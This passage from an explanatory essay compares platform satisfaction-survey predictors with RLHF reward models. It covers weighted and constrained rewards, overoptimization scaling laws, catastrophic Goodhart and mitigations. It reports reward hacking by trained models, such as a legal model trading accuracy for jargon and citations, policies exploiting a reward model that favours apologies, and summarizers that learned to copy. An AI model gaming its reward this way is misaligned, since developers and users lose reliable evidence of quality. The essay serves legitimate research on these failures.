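- If p is below 0.38, the video loses β × (0.38 − p).
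- Otherwise, the score stays the same.

The engineers chose the upper threshold so that 80% of boosts would be correct, and aimed for 60% of demotions to be correct at the lower one. About four in ten demotions could therefore be mistaken, but the penalty is almost zero just below 0.38 and grows as the prediction falls. The boost is fixed, so videos at 0.77 and 0.99 get the same amount, while one at 0.75 gets none.

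A 14-day A/B test produced these changes:

| Measure | Change | Range at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | +0.004 to +0.056 |
| Communication between users | +0.052 | +0.013 to +0.091 |
| Rate of likes | +0.169 | +0.069 to +0.269 |
| Rate of skips | −0.188 | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| Prevalence of reported content | −1.36 | −1.47 to −1.25 |
| Negative feedback overall | −1.527 | −1.622 to −1.432 |
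| Presses of "Not interested" | −2.6 | −3.9 to −1.3 |
| Reports relative to likes | −0.825 | −0.900 to −0.750 |

The header of the published table presents the figures as percentage changes, but the caption and text call them percentage points. The preprint, *Retentive Relevance* (2025), has the same contradiction. Percentage changes are more plausible because sessions per user is a count, which cannot change by a percentage point. A fall of 1.36 percentage points in reported content would also mean that reported content had made up more than 1% of the total, which seems very high.

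On that reading, the new ranking added three sessions per 10,000, with a margin of error running from less than one to almost six. Large platforms value small gains. Pinterest's engineers, in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), report a 0.1% increase in active users among the benefits of a new recommendation model. However, Bakhshi and colleagues list only the statistically significant changes. If they examined many measures, the increase in sessions, which is barely significant, could be due to chance. The falls in reports and negative feedback are stronger evidence because they are much larger than their margins of error.

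The small effect on sessions is unsurprising, even though the answers predicted return visits so well. The prediction test used people's own answers, which can contain information missing from the platform's records, while the ranking system used answers estimated from those records. Some of the gain in the prediction test may also reflect differences between people. If someone says she is "very likely" to return after almost any video, her answers help predict her visits but give the platform little reason to show her one video before another.

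### What retention can tell a platform

Platforms introduced surveys because behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people value. A platform that chooses survey questions because they predict retention is relying on behaviour again. Someone who stays up late watching random videos might truthfully answer that they were not worth his time and that he will probably return. The second answer better predicts his next visit, but a platform that acted on it could encourage a habit he would like to break.

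A platform still has reason to use retention, because survey questions can produce conflicting answers and it needs some way to choose between them. People can stop using a product that wastes their time, and a misleading title is more likely to get someone to click than to keep them coming back for weeks. The drop in reports and "not interested" feedback suggests that the new ranking did more than reinforce a habit, though a person can regret an evening of videos without finding any of them worth reporting.

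The period over which a platform measures results also matters. Staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey predictors correlated with long-term retention. Other predictors did not, and the result depended on the survey's wording, whether retention meant views or sessions, and the period measured. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. Bakhshi and colleagues have since published some, but it covers only the next day and a 14-day experiment. They presented their method in the preprint as a way to focus on long-term value, but they acknowledge in the published version that the results do not establish longer-run benefits to users.

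Survey answers may also identify videos that make people more likely to return, even if the answers do little to predict who will return. The question about interests did not significantly improve the forecast of next-day visits. Yet Meta reports that retention on Facebook Reels improved when it modestly boosted videos that its interest survey model rated highly and demoted those it rated poorly. A platform that rejected every question that didn't improve the forecast could therefore miss a useful one.

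The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) treats the preferences people state through a product's controls and settings as the most robust evidence of value, where a platform has them. By that standard, a platform serves someone badly if it ignores her request to see less of a subject, even if she keeps returning. The Institute acknowledges that only a fraction of users adopt such controls, so platforms would still need surveys and predictions for the rest.

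### Several rewards for one language model

A developer with several reward models can combine them in a weighted sum, usually along with a KL penalty:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … − β × KL penalty

Scores from reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so adding them to other scores works better than multiplying. If every reply to a prompt had its helpfulness score raised by five, the reply with the highest sum of helpfulness and safety would stay the same, but the reply with the highest product could change.

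In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta combined three rewards to train its chatbot. Two came from reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained on annotators' judgements. The third was the predicted chance that a user would react to a reply with a heart emoji (a "Love" reaction). Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and Meta trained versions with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on Love. Each reward scored replies to its own set of prompts, so the weights balanced three training tasks rather than three scores for the same reply.

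Meta chose the Love reaction partly because it correlated with retention. A 10-point increase in the share of a new user's first-day replies that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would be active 8 to 14 days later, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. This reasoning resembles that behind the survey about returning and has the same weakness. People who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to send hearts and to come back, so encouraging more hearts might not bring anyone back.

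In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, a Love weight of 0.1 raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Only about one reply in a thousand had received a Love reaction before, so even the larger gain meant fewer than three more per 10,000 replies. In offline tests, average helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one, and safety also fell slightly. Han and colleagues considered the lower weight the better balance. Calculation can't determine how much helpfulness to give up for more Love reactions, and developers have to make a similar judgment whenever they change the mix of objectives, as OpenAI did for an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

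OpenAI has also used multiplication. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe safety training used for GPT-5. One model scores how well a reply follows OpenAI's written content policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness on the same range. The reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

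The helpfulness and safety scales both have a meaningful zero, so multiplying the scores makes sense. Suppose someone asks how car thieves work, and the policy allows only a broad overview. A detailed guide might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while an overview scores 0.5 and 1. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the guide has the higher weighted sum (0.69 to 0.65), but the overview has the higher product (0.5 to 0.18).

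The product has no explicit weights, but the safety scale determines how much safety counts relative to helpfulness. If the safety model gave the guide 0.6 instead of 0.2, the guide's reward would rise to 0.54, the highest of the responses. When OpenAI decides how severely to mark a borderline violation, it is therefore also deciding how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

### Targets instead of weights

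Constrained RLHF gives each reward a target and lets the weights change during training. An early example is *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023). It starts from the idea that a reward may be a useful proxy only up to a certain level, beyond which higher scores accompany worse output. Moskovitz and colleagues call this level the proxy point. Training on a fixed weighted sum keeps pushing each reward up after it passes its proxy point.

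One version of their method keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model, on the condition that each reward reaches its target and stays there. In simplified form, the policy maximizes:

−KL(π, π₀) + Σ μᵢ × (average reward i − target i)

The Lagrange multipliers μᵢ are adjustable weights. If the target for a helpfulness reward is 0.5 and the policy averages 0.4, the multiplier rises and training gives helpfulness more weight. If the average rises to 0.6, the multiplier falls and can become negative, which pushes the reward back down. Kuaishou's learned ranker also adjusts its own weights. It increases a signal's weight when the latest version of the model ranks videos worse on that signal than the previous version did.

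Moskovitz and colleagues tested several kinds of constraint on GPT-2, a small language model, using the task of writing the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking or informing. They used an average of other automatic text measures in place of human judgement.

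The version that held both rewards at their targets had the best final results, slightly ahead of one that set only minimum levels. Both beat ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers had chosen those weights from ten trial runs. A version that maximized the rewards but capped each one did less well, probably because its training was less stable.

The results depended on accurate targets. Raising or lowering them by 10% made the output worse, and the best targets for the two rewards together differed from those for each reward alone. A developer still needs a trusted measure of quality to find the right targets, which is expensive if people have to provide the ratings. The experiment also used only two rewards and no human raters, so it did not test how well the method would work for a modern chatbot.

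*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies a version of this approach to a learned reward model instead of rule-based measures. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a common form in which the policy maximizes one main objective while others must meet minimum standards. Moskovitz and colleagues had acknowledged that standard theoretical guarantees for this kind of training covered the average of all the policies produced along the way but not the final one, and the 2026 paper also addresses this gap.

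A minimum safety score stops the policy from trading away too much safety for helpfulness, while a cap on the helpfulness score limits the damage if very high scores are misleading. In both cases, the developer has to choose a level instead of a weight. A level may be easier to explain, because "at least this safe" has a clearer meaning than a weight of 0.3.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

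Platforms can test new weights on live users with relatively little computation, because changing the ranking formula does not require retraining the models that make the predictions. In RLHF, testing new weights usually requires training another version of the language model. At Meta, each round of reinforcement learning for the chatbot took 256 high-end processors one or two days, which limits how many combinations a developer can try.

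Live tests can also reveal problems that offline tests miss. For example, He and colleagues repeatedly found that a Kuaishou model that predicted both viewing time and reactions better in offline tests led to more viewing but fewer reactions when they deployed it. But an experiment on retention measures only what its users do before it ends, so it would not detect harm to someone outside the experiment, such as the owner of a car stolen with a chatbot's help.

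A written policy can rule out such help in advance, and offline tests can check many rare but dangerous requests. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and four replies per prompt from each model. A reasoning model graded the replies. The model trained with the new reward was safer on requests that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. The test measured how well the replies followed OpenAI's policy as the grader interpreted it, so it would not reveal whether the policy itself misjudged what users needed.

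Meta's chatbot experiment used offline scores for helpfulness and safety and a live test for Love reactions. Meta had chosen that reaction partly on the basis of retention, but Han and colleagues did not report whether the new versions brought more users back. They list retention among the signals to explore in future and warn that such long-term outcomes are much harder to model.

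## What happens when a predicted rating is optimized too hard

Overoptimization means pushing a proxy so far that the real goal stops improving or gets worse while the proxy keeps rising. Constrained RLHF is one attempt to prevent it. Part of the problem appears before any training, as soon as someone picks the item with the highest predicted rating.

### Picking the best of 100

Suppose the true values of 100 videos are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A predictor gives each video a score equal to its true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. If the platform picks the video with the highest score, that score will average about 3.55, but the video's true value will average only about 1.77.

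A video can win because it is good or because its error happens to be large and positive. Value and error vary equally in this example, so on average each supplies half of the winning score. In general, the expected value of a video with a given score is:

expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

If the variance of the error were 3 instead of 1, the winner would score about 5.02 and be worth about 1.25. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's worth and pays too much.

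Even so, choosing from a larger pool still helps:

| Videos in the pool | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The winning video's value always falls short of its score, but that value still rises with the score, because a higher score is always evidence of a higher value. Halving every score would make the scores right on average, but it wouldn't change their order, so the platform would pick the same video.

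### When errors are extreme or systematic

This result depends on errors being rarely extreme and independent of a video's value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out what happens when either condition fails.

Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. If true values have a much lighter tail, the highest scores come almost entirely from huge errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that, in this case, as the score required for selection rises, the expected true value of the selected item falls back towards the average of the whole pool. Choosing the top scorer from an enormous pool would then be no better than choosing at random. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

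Even with a KL penalty, a policy can raise its average reward without its replies getting much better. Suppose a reply from the reference model has a 1/t³ chance of a reward above t, so rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion replies. A policy that produced such rewards 1% of the time would raise the average reward by more than 10, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only about 0.15. Producing rewards above a million in one reply in 100,000 would give a similar gain with a divergence of about 0.0003. In both cases, nearly all replies would be the same as before, so their average quality would hardly change. If the reference model's rewards instead followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 50.

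Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. They scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written sequences and ran an automated search for text with unusually high scores. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, one was ambiguous, and the search found no extreme scores. These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for these two models, although no search can cover every possible sequence.

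A survey predictor that outputs a probability is safe from this particular failure because its errors cannot exceed 1. It is less protected if the ranking formula multiplies that probability by predicted viewing time, which has no such limit.

Errors can also do damage without being extreme if they depend on an item's true value. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, only mediocre videos, with true values between −1 and 1, have errors in their scores. These errors have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero at every true value. Videos that score 2 have an average true value of 0.87, but those that score 4 average only 0.29, because almost all the videos that score 4 are mediocre ones with large errors.

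Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, sort such failures into four kinds, using a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant:

- **Regressional:** choosing by a noisy score partly selects for noise, as with the 100 videos.
- **Extremal:** a pattern that holds in the training data breaks down outside it. If longer answers were usually better in the data, a reward model may favour answers far longer than anyone wants.
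- **Causal:** a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
- **Adversarial:** someone deliberately manipulates the proxy.

Regressional error like that in the first example reduces the gains from optimization but does not reverse them. If quality falls as the score rises, there must also be another problem.

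### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure how far developers could optimize against a reward model before quality fell. This would have taken a great many human judgements, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth.

The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

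They optimized with reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies to a prompt and the one with the highest reward-model score is kept. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for 100 replies and 5.9 for 1,000.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and R is the gain in gold score over the original model, the curves are:

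best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and b reflects how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Gao and colleagues link b mainly to extremal failures, which occur as the policy moves away from the replies on which the reward model was accurate. They chose the formulas for their fit to the data, and the one for reinforcement learning probably fails when d is close to zero. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results only for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

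Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

- For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b).
- For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b times that distance.

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2. The gain from best-of-n then peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 replies per prompt. At d = 5 the gain is zero, and beyond that the output is worse than the original model's. Stopping at half the peak distance gives three quarters of the maximum gain and takes only about 12 replies per prompt. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore loses little by stopping early.

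Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, *a* stayed about the same while *b* fell, so the peak was higher and came later. More comparisons also helped, though the improvement was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

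A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence and only made training settle sooner, much like stopping early. The researchers warn that this finding about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

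The main limitation is that the gold model was itself trained on people's choices and had its own errors, so a reply that exploited those errors would count as a real improvement. The experiment measured how far the proxy drifted from the gold model, but not any drift between the gold model and what people wanted.

### Evidence from newer models

Later experiments found the same pattern with other methods and with outcomes that are easier to check. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. The researchers measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output, so this test also relied on a model's judgement.

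Mathematics avoids that problem because the answers are either right or wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem, then had a reward model pick one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. The extra answers gave the reward model more chances to overrate a wrong one.

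*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model that became less accurate during reinforcement learning on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 test questions dropped from 50% to 33%. By the end, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only four right that it had previously missed. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The recorded KL divergence at step 45 was below 0.01, so only an extremely tight KL limit would have stopped the decline.

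A rising average can also hide a specific failure. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots trained with a learned visual reward succeeded at their task more often overall, but one kind of mistake became more common.

Stronger optimization does not always lower the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the true reward from best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how true quality varies with the proxy score.

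In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to train much smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could achieve grew roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises that square root by only about 40%, from 2.5 to 3.6.

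Their theory treats optimization as choosing among random values from a normal distribution, much like picking from the 100 videos. It implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow in proportion to ln M. Optimizing less wastes information in the data, and optimizing more risks overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues tested this by selecting or reweighting replies that a language model had already written, with another model supplying the preferences in place of people. They say the theory still needs to be tested with human preferences and actual policy training, among other things.

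### Countermeasures

The simplest remedy is to stop optimizing before the true reward peaks. Khalaf and colleagues developed a method that finds the best number of replies for best-of-n, relying on the true reward having at most one turning point. The method needs examples with known true rewards, so developers still have to collect some trustworthy judgements, but deciding when to stop takes fewer of them than training would.

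Developers can also combine the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble. If four predictors had independent errors, averaging their scores would raise the value of the winner among 100 videos from 1.77 to 2.24. If half of the error variance were common to all four, the value would rise only to 1.97, and adding more predictors could not raise it above about 2.05. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors, which helps explain why *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection from ensembles as partial.

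A more cautious approach is to lower a reply's score when the reward model is likely to be unreliable. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable result, and that accounting for the reward model's uncertainty can correct this. Yu, Wu and Block estimated uncertainty by training a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representations of typical answers. When this network made a large error on a new answer, the answer was probably unusual, so they reduced its score accordingly. With 512 answers, this raised accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 71.5% to 81.1%.

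Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked almost as well, at 80.3%. On harder and more varied problems, it scored 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combination. The results therefore support avoiding unusual answers more clearly than they support this way of using a reward model. Typical answers are often correct in mathematics, but the same penalty for being unusual could count against an original essay or a video that a viewer would love.

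Other methods correct the reward model itself. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly, which a policy can exploit by apologizing in every reply. The paper proposes continually adjusting the reward model during training, using the policy's internal state, so that the policy cannot exploit a fixed weakness for long.

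Developers can also collect fresh human comparisons and retrain the reward model, as Meta did for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of covering the same distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each:

extra gain = b × d × ln k

A second round adds 0.69bd, but a ninth adds only 0.12bd. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed. The researchers tested neither assumption. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that retraining slows overoptimization with diminishing returns.

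### Ranking as selection

A platform that ranks candidates by predicted satisfaction is doing something close to best-of-n, with videos in place of replies. Picking the top video from a random pool of 500 gives a KL divergence of about 5.2. The size of the catalogue sets an upper limit, which can be high. Picking the top video from all 381,150 in *SAQRec*'s data would give about 11.9, more than in the largest best-of-n test that Gao and colleagues ran. Platforms usually mix the prediction with other objectives and show many videos instead of one, so the actual optimization pressure on a survey predictor is probably much lower.

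A platform gains more from selection when its predictor is more accurate. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its survey predictors typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, compared with 0.71 between score and value in the example of the 100 videos. With a correlation of 0.2 and normal distributions, the highest-scoring of 100 videos would get an answer only about half a standard deviation above average. Part of the mismatch must come from the answers, since a viewer's mood can change a rating. The predictor may therefore track underlying satisfaction better than a correlation of 0.2 implies.

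Several platforms also reported that the same predictor performed differently on different kinds of content, such as cats and politics. If its errors were larger for political videos, more of those videos would get very high scores by mistake. They would then appear at the top too often, even if the predictor did not overrate political videos on average.

### Creators and retraining

The catalogue sets a limit only while it stays the same. When early search engines ranked pages by how well their text matched a query, website owners filled their pages with popular search terms. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (2024) treats this as a case of adversarial Goodhart. Something similar happened on Facebook, where a 2019 analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that people outside the US, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups for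 Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly reposted content that had already drawn a lot of engagement.

Creators could adapt to a survey predictor in the same way without knowing it exists. Suppose the predictor has learned that viewers like repair tutorials with calm narration. Calm tutorials get more views, and other creators copy the style, including some who know nothing about repairs. Calm narration is then no longer a sign of good advice, so the predictor becomes less accurate even though nobody changed it.

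*CHASE* (2026) studies this process by keeping a ranking system fixed while a population of documents repeatedly adapts to it. Such work treats the content as part of what the ranking changes, which an ordinary A/B test cannot do. If 1% of users get a new ranking, creators have little reason to respond to it, and any new videos they do make will reach both groups. Cunningham and colleagues note that even the long-running comparisons with chronological feeds measured effects only on viewers.

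Retraining could help platforms correct a survey predictor's errors. Christakopoulou and colleagues trained Google's recommender continuously on new interactions, and a platform can also retrain a survey predictor on new answers. If the predictor overrates a video, the platform shows it widely, some viewers report dissatisfaction, and the next version can correct the mistake. Collecting new survey answers in this way is much like collecting fresh comparisons in RLHF.

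However, this correction works mainly for overrated videos. If the predictor underrates a video, the platform seldom shows it and gets few answers that could reveal the mistake. Even for overrated videos, correction can be slow. At Kuaishou's rate of about one answer per 10,000 views, a video would need about a million views to collect 100 answers. A platform can get more answers about underrated videos by showing some videos at random and surveying the people who watch them, but this makes some recommendations worse.

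### Has it happened with surveys?

The clearest evidence of overoptimization would be an experiment in which predicted survey answers rose while real answers, or an independent measure of users' interests, fell. None of the platform studies described so far reports this. In the tests at Google, Kuaishou and Meta, real survey answers improved, which counts against serious overoptimization at the optimization strength and over the period tested. But platforms publish only a small part of their experiments and have little reason to publicize failures, so the lack of a published case is weak evidence that overoptimization never happens.

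Ordinary tests could miss this problem partly because they are short. Tests used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and the effects of ranking changes can reverse after that. Facebook and YouTube both saw such reversals, though neither case involved a survey predictor. When Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

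Small declines are also hard to detect. If 80% of answers are favourable, a platform needs about 40,000 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 79.2%. At Kuaishou's response rate, that would take about 400 million views per group. A large platform can get that many views across its whole feed, but not for a subject that makes up a tiny share of viewing. Workshop participants also found it hard to get anything except a 4 or 5 on five-point scales, which makes it hard to distinguish good videos from excellent ones.

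Even a perfectly measured rise in survey answers would not prove that recommendations had improved, because the test and the predictor rely on the same survey. Because of nonresponse bias, answers could improve while viewers who don't respond become less satisfied. Answers could also improve because viewers enjoyed more false claims without recognizing them as false. In both cases, the predictor would accurately predict a misleading survey result.

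Broader measures are more independent but often too imprecise to detect changes in satisfaction. Facebook's internal research found that ranking changes usually had no statistically significant effect on whether users were satisfied with its products, even in large experiments. A real decline of the same size would have been just as hard to detect.

A more direct test would run the ranking formula with several different weights on the survey predictor, each for many months, to see whether real survey answers and independent outcomes level off or fall as the weight increases, as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Meta's chatbot experiment came close to this test. A higher weight on predicted Love reactions brought more real ones but reduced helpfulness further. The predictor still tracked the reaction it was trained to predict, but the reaction had become a worse indicator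 of whether the replies were helpful.

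## Which came first, and what each field took from the other

By December 2015, Facebook was ranking some viral posts lower because of what a majority of surveyed users said about them. In February 2016, it announced in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* that its ranking would also consider how likely a user was to want a post at the top of the feed, in addition to how likely the user was to like, share or comment on it. Facebook had been asking people to rate posts in this way, so the new estimate was probably a survey predictor, although the company gave no technical details.

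YouTube's published papers point to a later date. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) mentions surveys inside the product, but describes a model trained on what people watched because that data was far more plentiful. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranking system with engagement objectives, which include clicks and watch time, and satisfaction objectives, which include likes and the ratings users leave on recommendations. Companies can use a method for years before they describe it, so both practices may have started earlier.

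### The line behind RLHF

Researchers were training software on people's reactions well before 2015. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2001 system that learned directly from rewards people gave it. They also describe TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. A person gives feedback while a software agent attempts a task, and TAMER treats each reaction as a measure of how good the agent's action is in the long run. In 2011, two groups independently proposed learning from comparisons between behaviours instead.

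The proposal that most resembles a satisfaction survey came from Paul Christiano in 2016. He called it semi-supervised reinforcement learning, and in it an agent gets feedback on only some of its experiences. Early discussions assumed this feedback would be ratings of single experiences, like the stars a viewer gives one video in a survey.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled up learning from comparisons to large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game. They chose the better clip, called the two equal or said they could not compare them. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained on the model's scores and produced new clips. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agent did. At three to five seconds per comparison, the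 hour or so of human time needed to teach a simulated robot a backflip would cover roughly 700 to 1,200 comparisons. The researchers assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, to allow for careless answers like those TikTok later found in its surveys.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2. Labellers chose the best of four continuations of a text. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained GPT-2 against it, with a KL penalty to keep GPT-2 close to the original model. When the model was trained on 5,000 choices about style, people preferred its text to the original model's about 86% of the time. OpenAI announced the work in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* on 19 September 2019, the same month that Zhao and colleagues presented their YouTube system.

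Which field came first depends on what counts as the method. Facebook's announcement came 16 months before Christiano and colleagues' paper and more than three years before Ziegler and colleagues', but about seven years after TAMER. Platforms were the first to use predicted opinions in a product with a mass audience, since OpenAI made InstructGPT its default only in 2022. If the method only requires predicting an opinion that someone has not given, recommender systems have used it since the 1990s to estimate missing star ratings. However, those systems were not trained by reinforcement learning, and they relied on ratings that users volunteered.

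### What the papers cite

An earlier date does not show that one field borrowed from the other. Christiano and colleagues say that their basic approach follows papers by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for preferences closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and others. They take the Bradley-Terry model from its original 1952 paper and compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players. Their review of related work does not mention satisfaction surveys on platforms.

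Ziegler and colleagues credit Christiano and colleagues for the use of comparisons. They credit the KL penalty to Jaques and others, who trained models to generate music and conversation. The rest of their review covers research on language, such as translation and summarization.

One of their experiments used Amazon product reviews. To test the method cheaply, they replaced the labeller with a program they had trained on the reviews to judge whether a text was positive or negative. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the reward model was nearly as useful for training as the program. The experiment is not evidence that the researchers borrowed from recommender systems, because the reviews served only as examples of positive and negative writing, and the program did not predict whether a customer would like a product.

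Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI also found a misleading proxy in their own data. For summarization, they told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and some labellers may have treated copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. OpenAI acknowledged that the labellers' preferences did not always match its own. Ziegler and colleagues warned that approval from the same pool of labellers shows only that the training worked, and that the labellers' judgements might still miss what matters. Recommender platforms had already learned much the same about clicks, which misleading titles could attract.

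Informal influence remains possible. Three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper worked at DeepMind, which has the same parent company as YouTube, and ideas could have passed between them in conversation without being cited. Both fields could have taken their similar mathematics from older statistics, so the similarity does not show that one influenced the other. By 2012, recommender researchers were already using the logistic loss on the difference between two scores in Bayesian personalized ranking, a method that learns from behaviour. The evidence supports the claim that platforms used survey predictions before developers trained language models on human preferences, but it does not show that RLHF descends from platform surveys.

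### A support bot between the two fields

A customer-support chatbot at Microsoft had features of both systems. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers used reinforcement learning to improve the Microsoft Virtual Agent, which helps people with products such as Windows and Xbox. When someone described a problem, a policy chose whether to offer a prepared solution, ask a clarifying question or give up. After offering a solution, the bot asked whether the solution had helped, and the answer became the main reward. In the Windows settings menu, a related policy worked as a recommender, suggesting up to six of about 3,000 solutions before the user had typed anything.

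Most users did not answer the question, so the engineers trained a model on the conversations that had answers and used it to fill in the missing rewards. Its inputs included whether the bot had gone straight to a solution and whether the user had clicked "None of the above". The engineers advise against using requests for a human agent as an input. Such requests would predict the answers well, but they probably result from the bad experience that the reward is meant to measure. Training on the filled-in rewards gave better results on unseen data than training directly on the reward used for evaluation, though the engineers give no figures. They did not know whether users who did not answer differed from those who did.

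Like OpenAI, Microsoft penalized a new policy for moving away from an earlier one, but for a different reason. The engineers wanted to estimate how well a new policy would do from conversations that the old policy had already produced. Each conversation gets a weight w, the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The effective sample size is then:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / sum of w²

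If 100 conversations have equal weights, their effective sample size is 100. If one has a weight of 50 and the other 99 have weights of 0.5, the effective sample size is only about four, because one conversation dominates the estimate. Keeping the new policy close to the old one evens out the weights. At Microsoft, this increased the effective sample size up to fivefold without much effect on the average reward. Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty mainly to keep the text coherent and within the range where the reward model was accurate.

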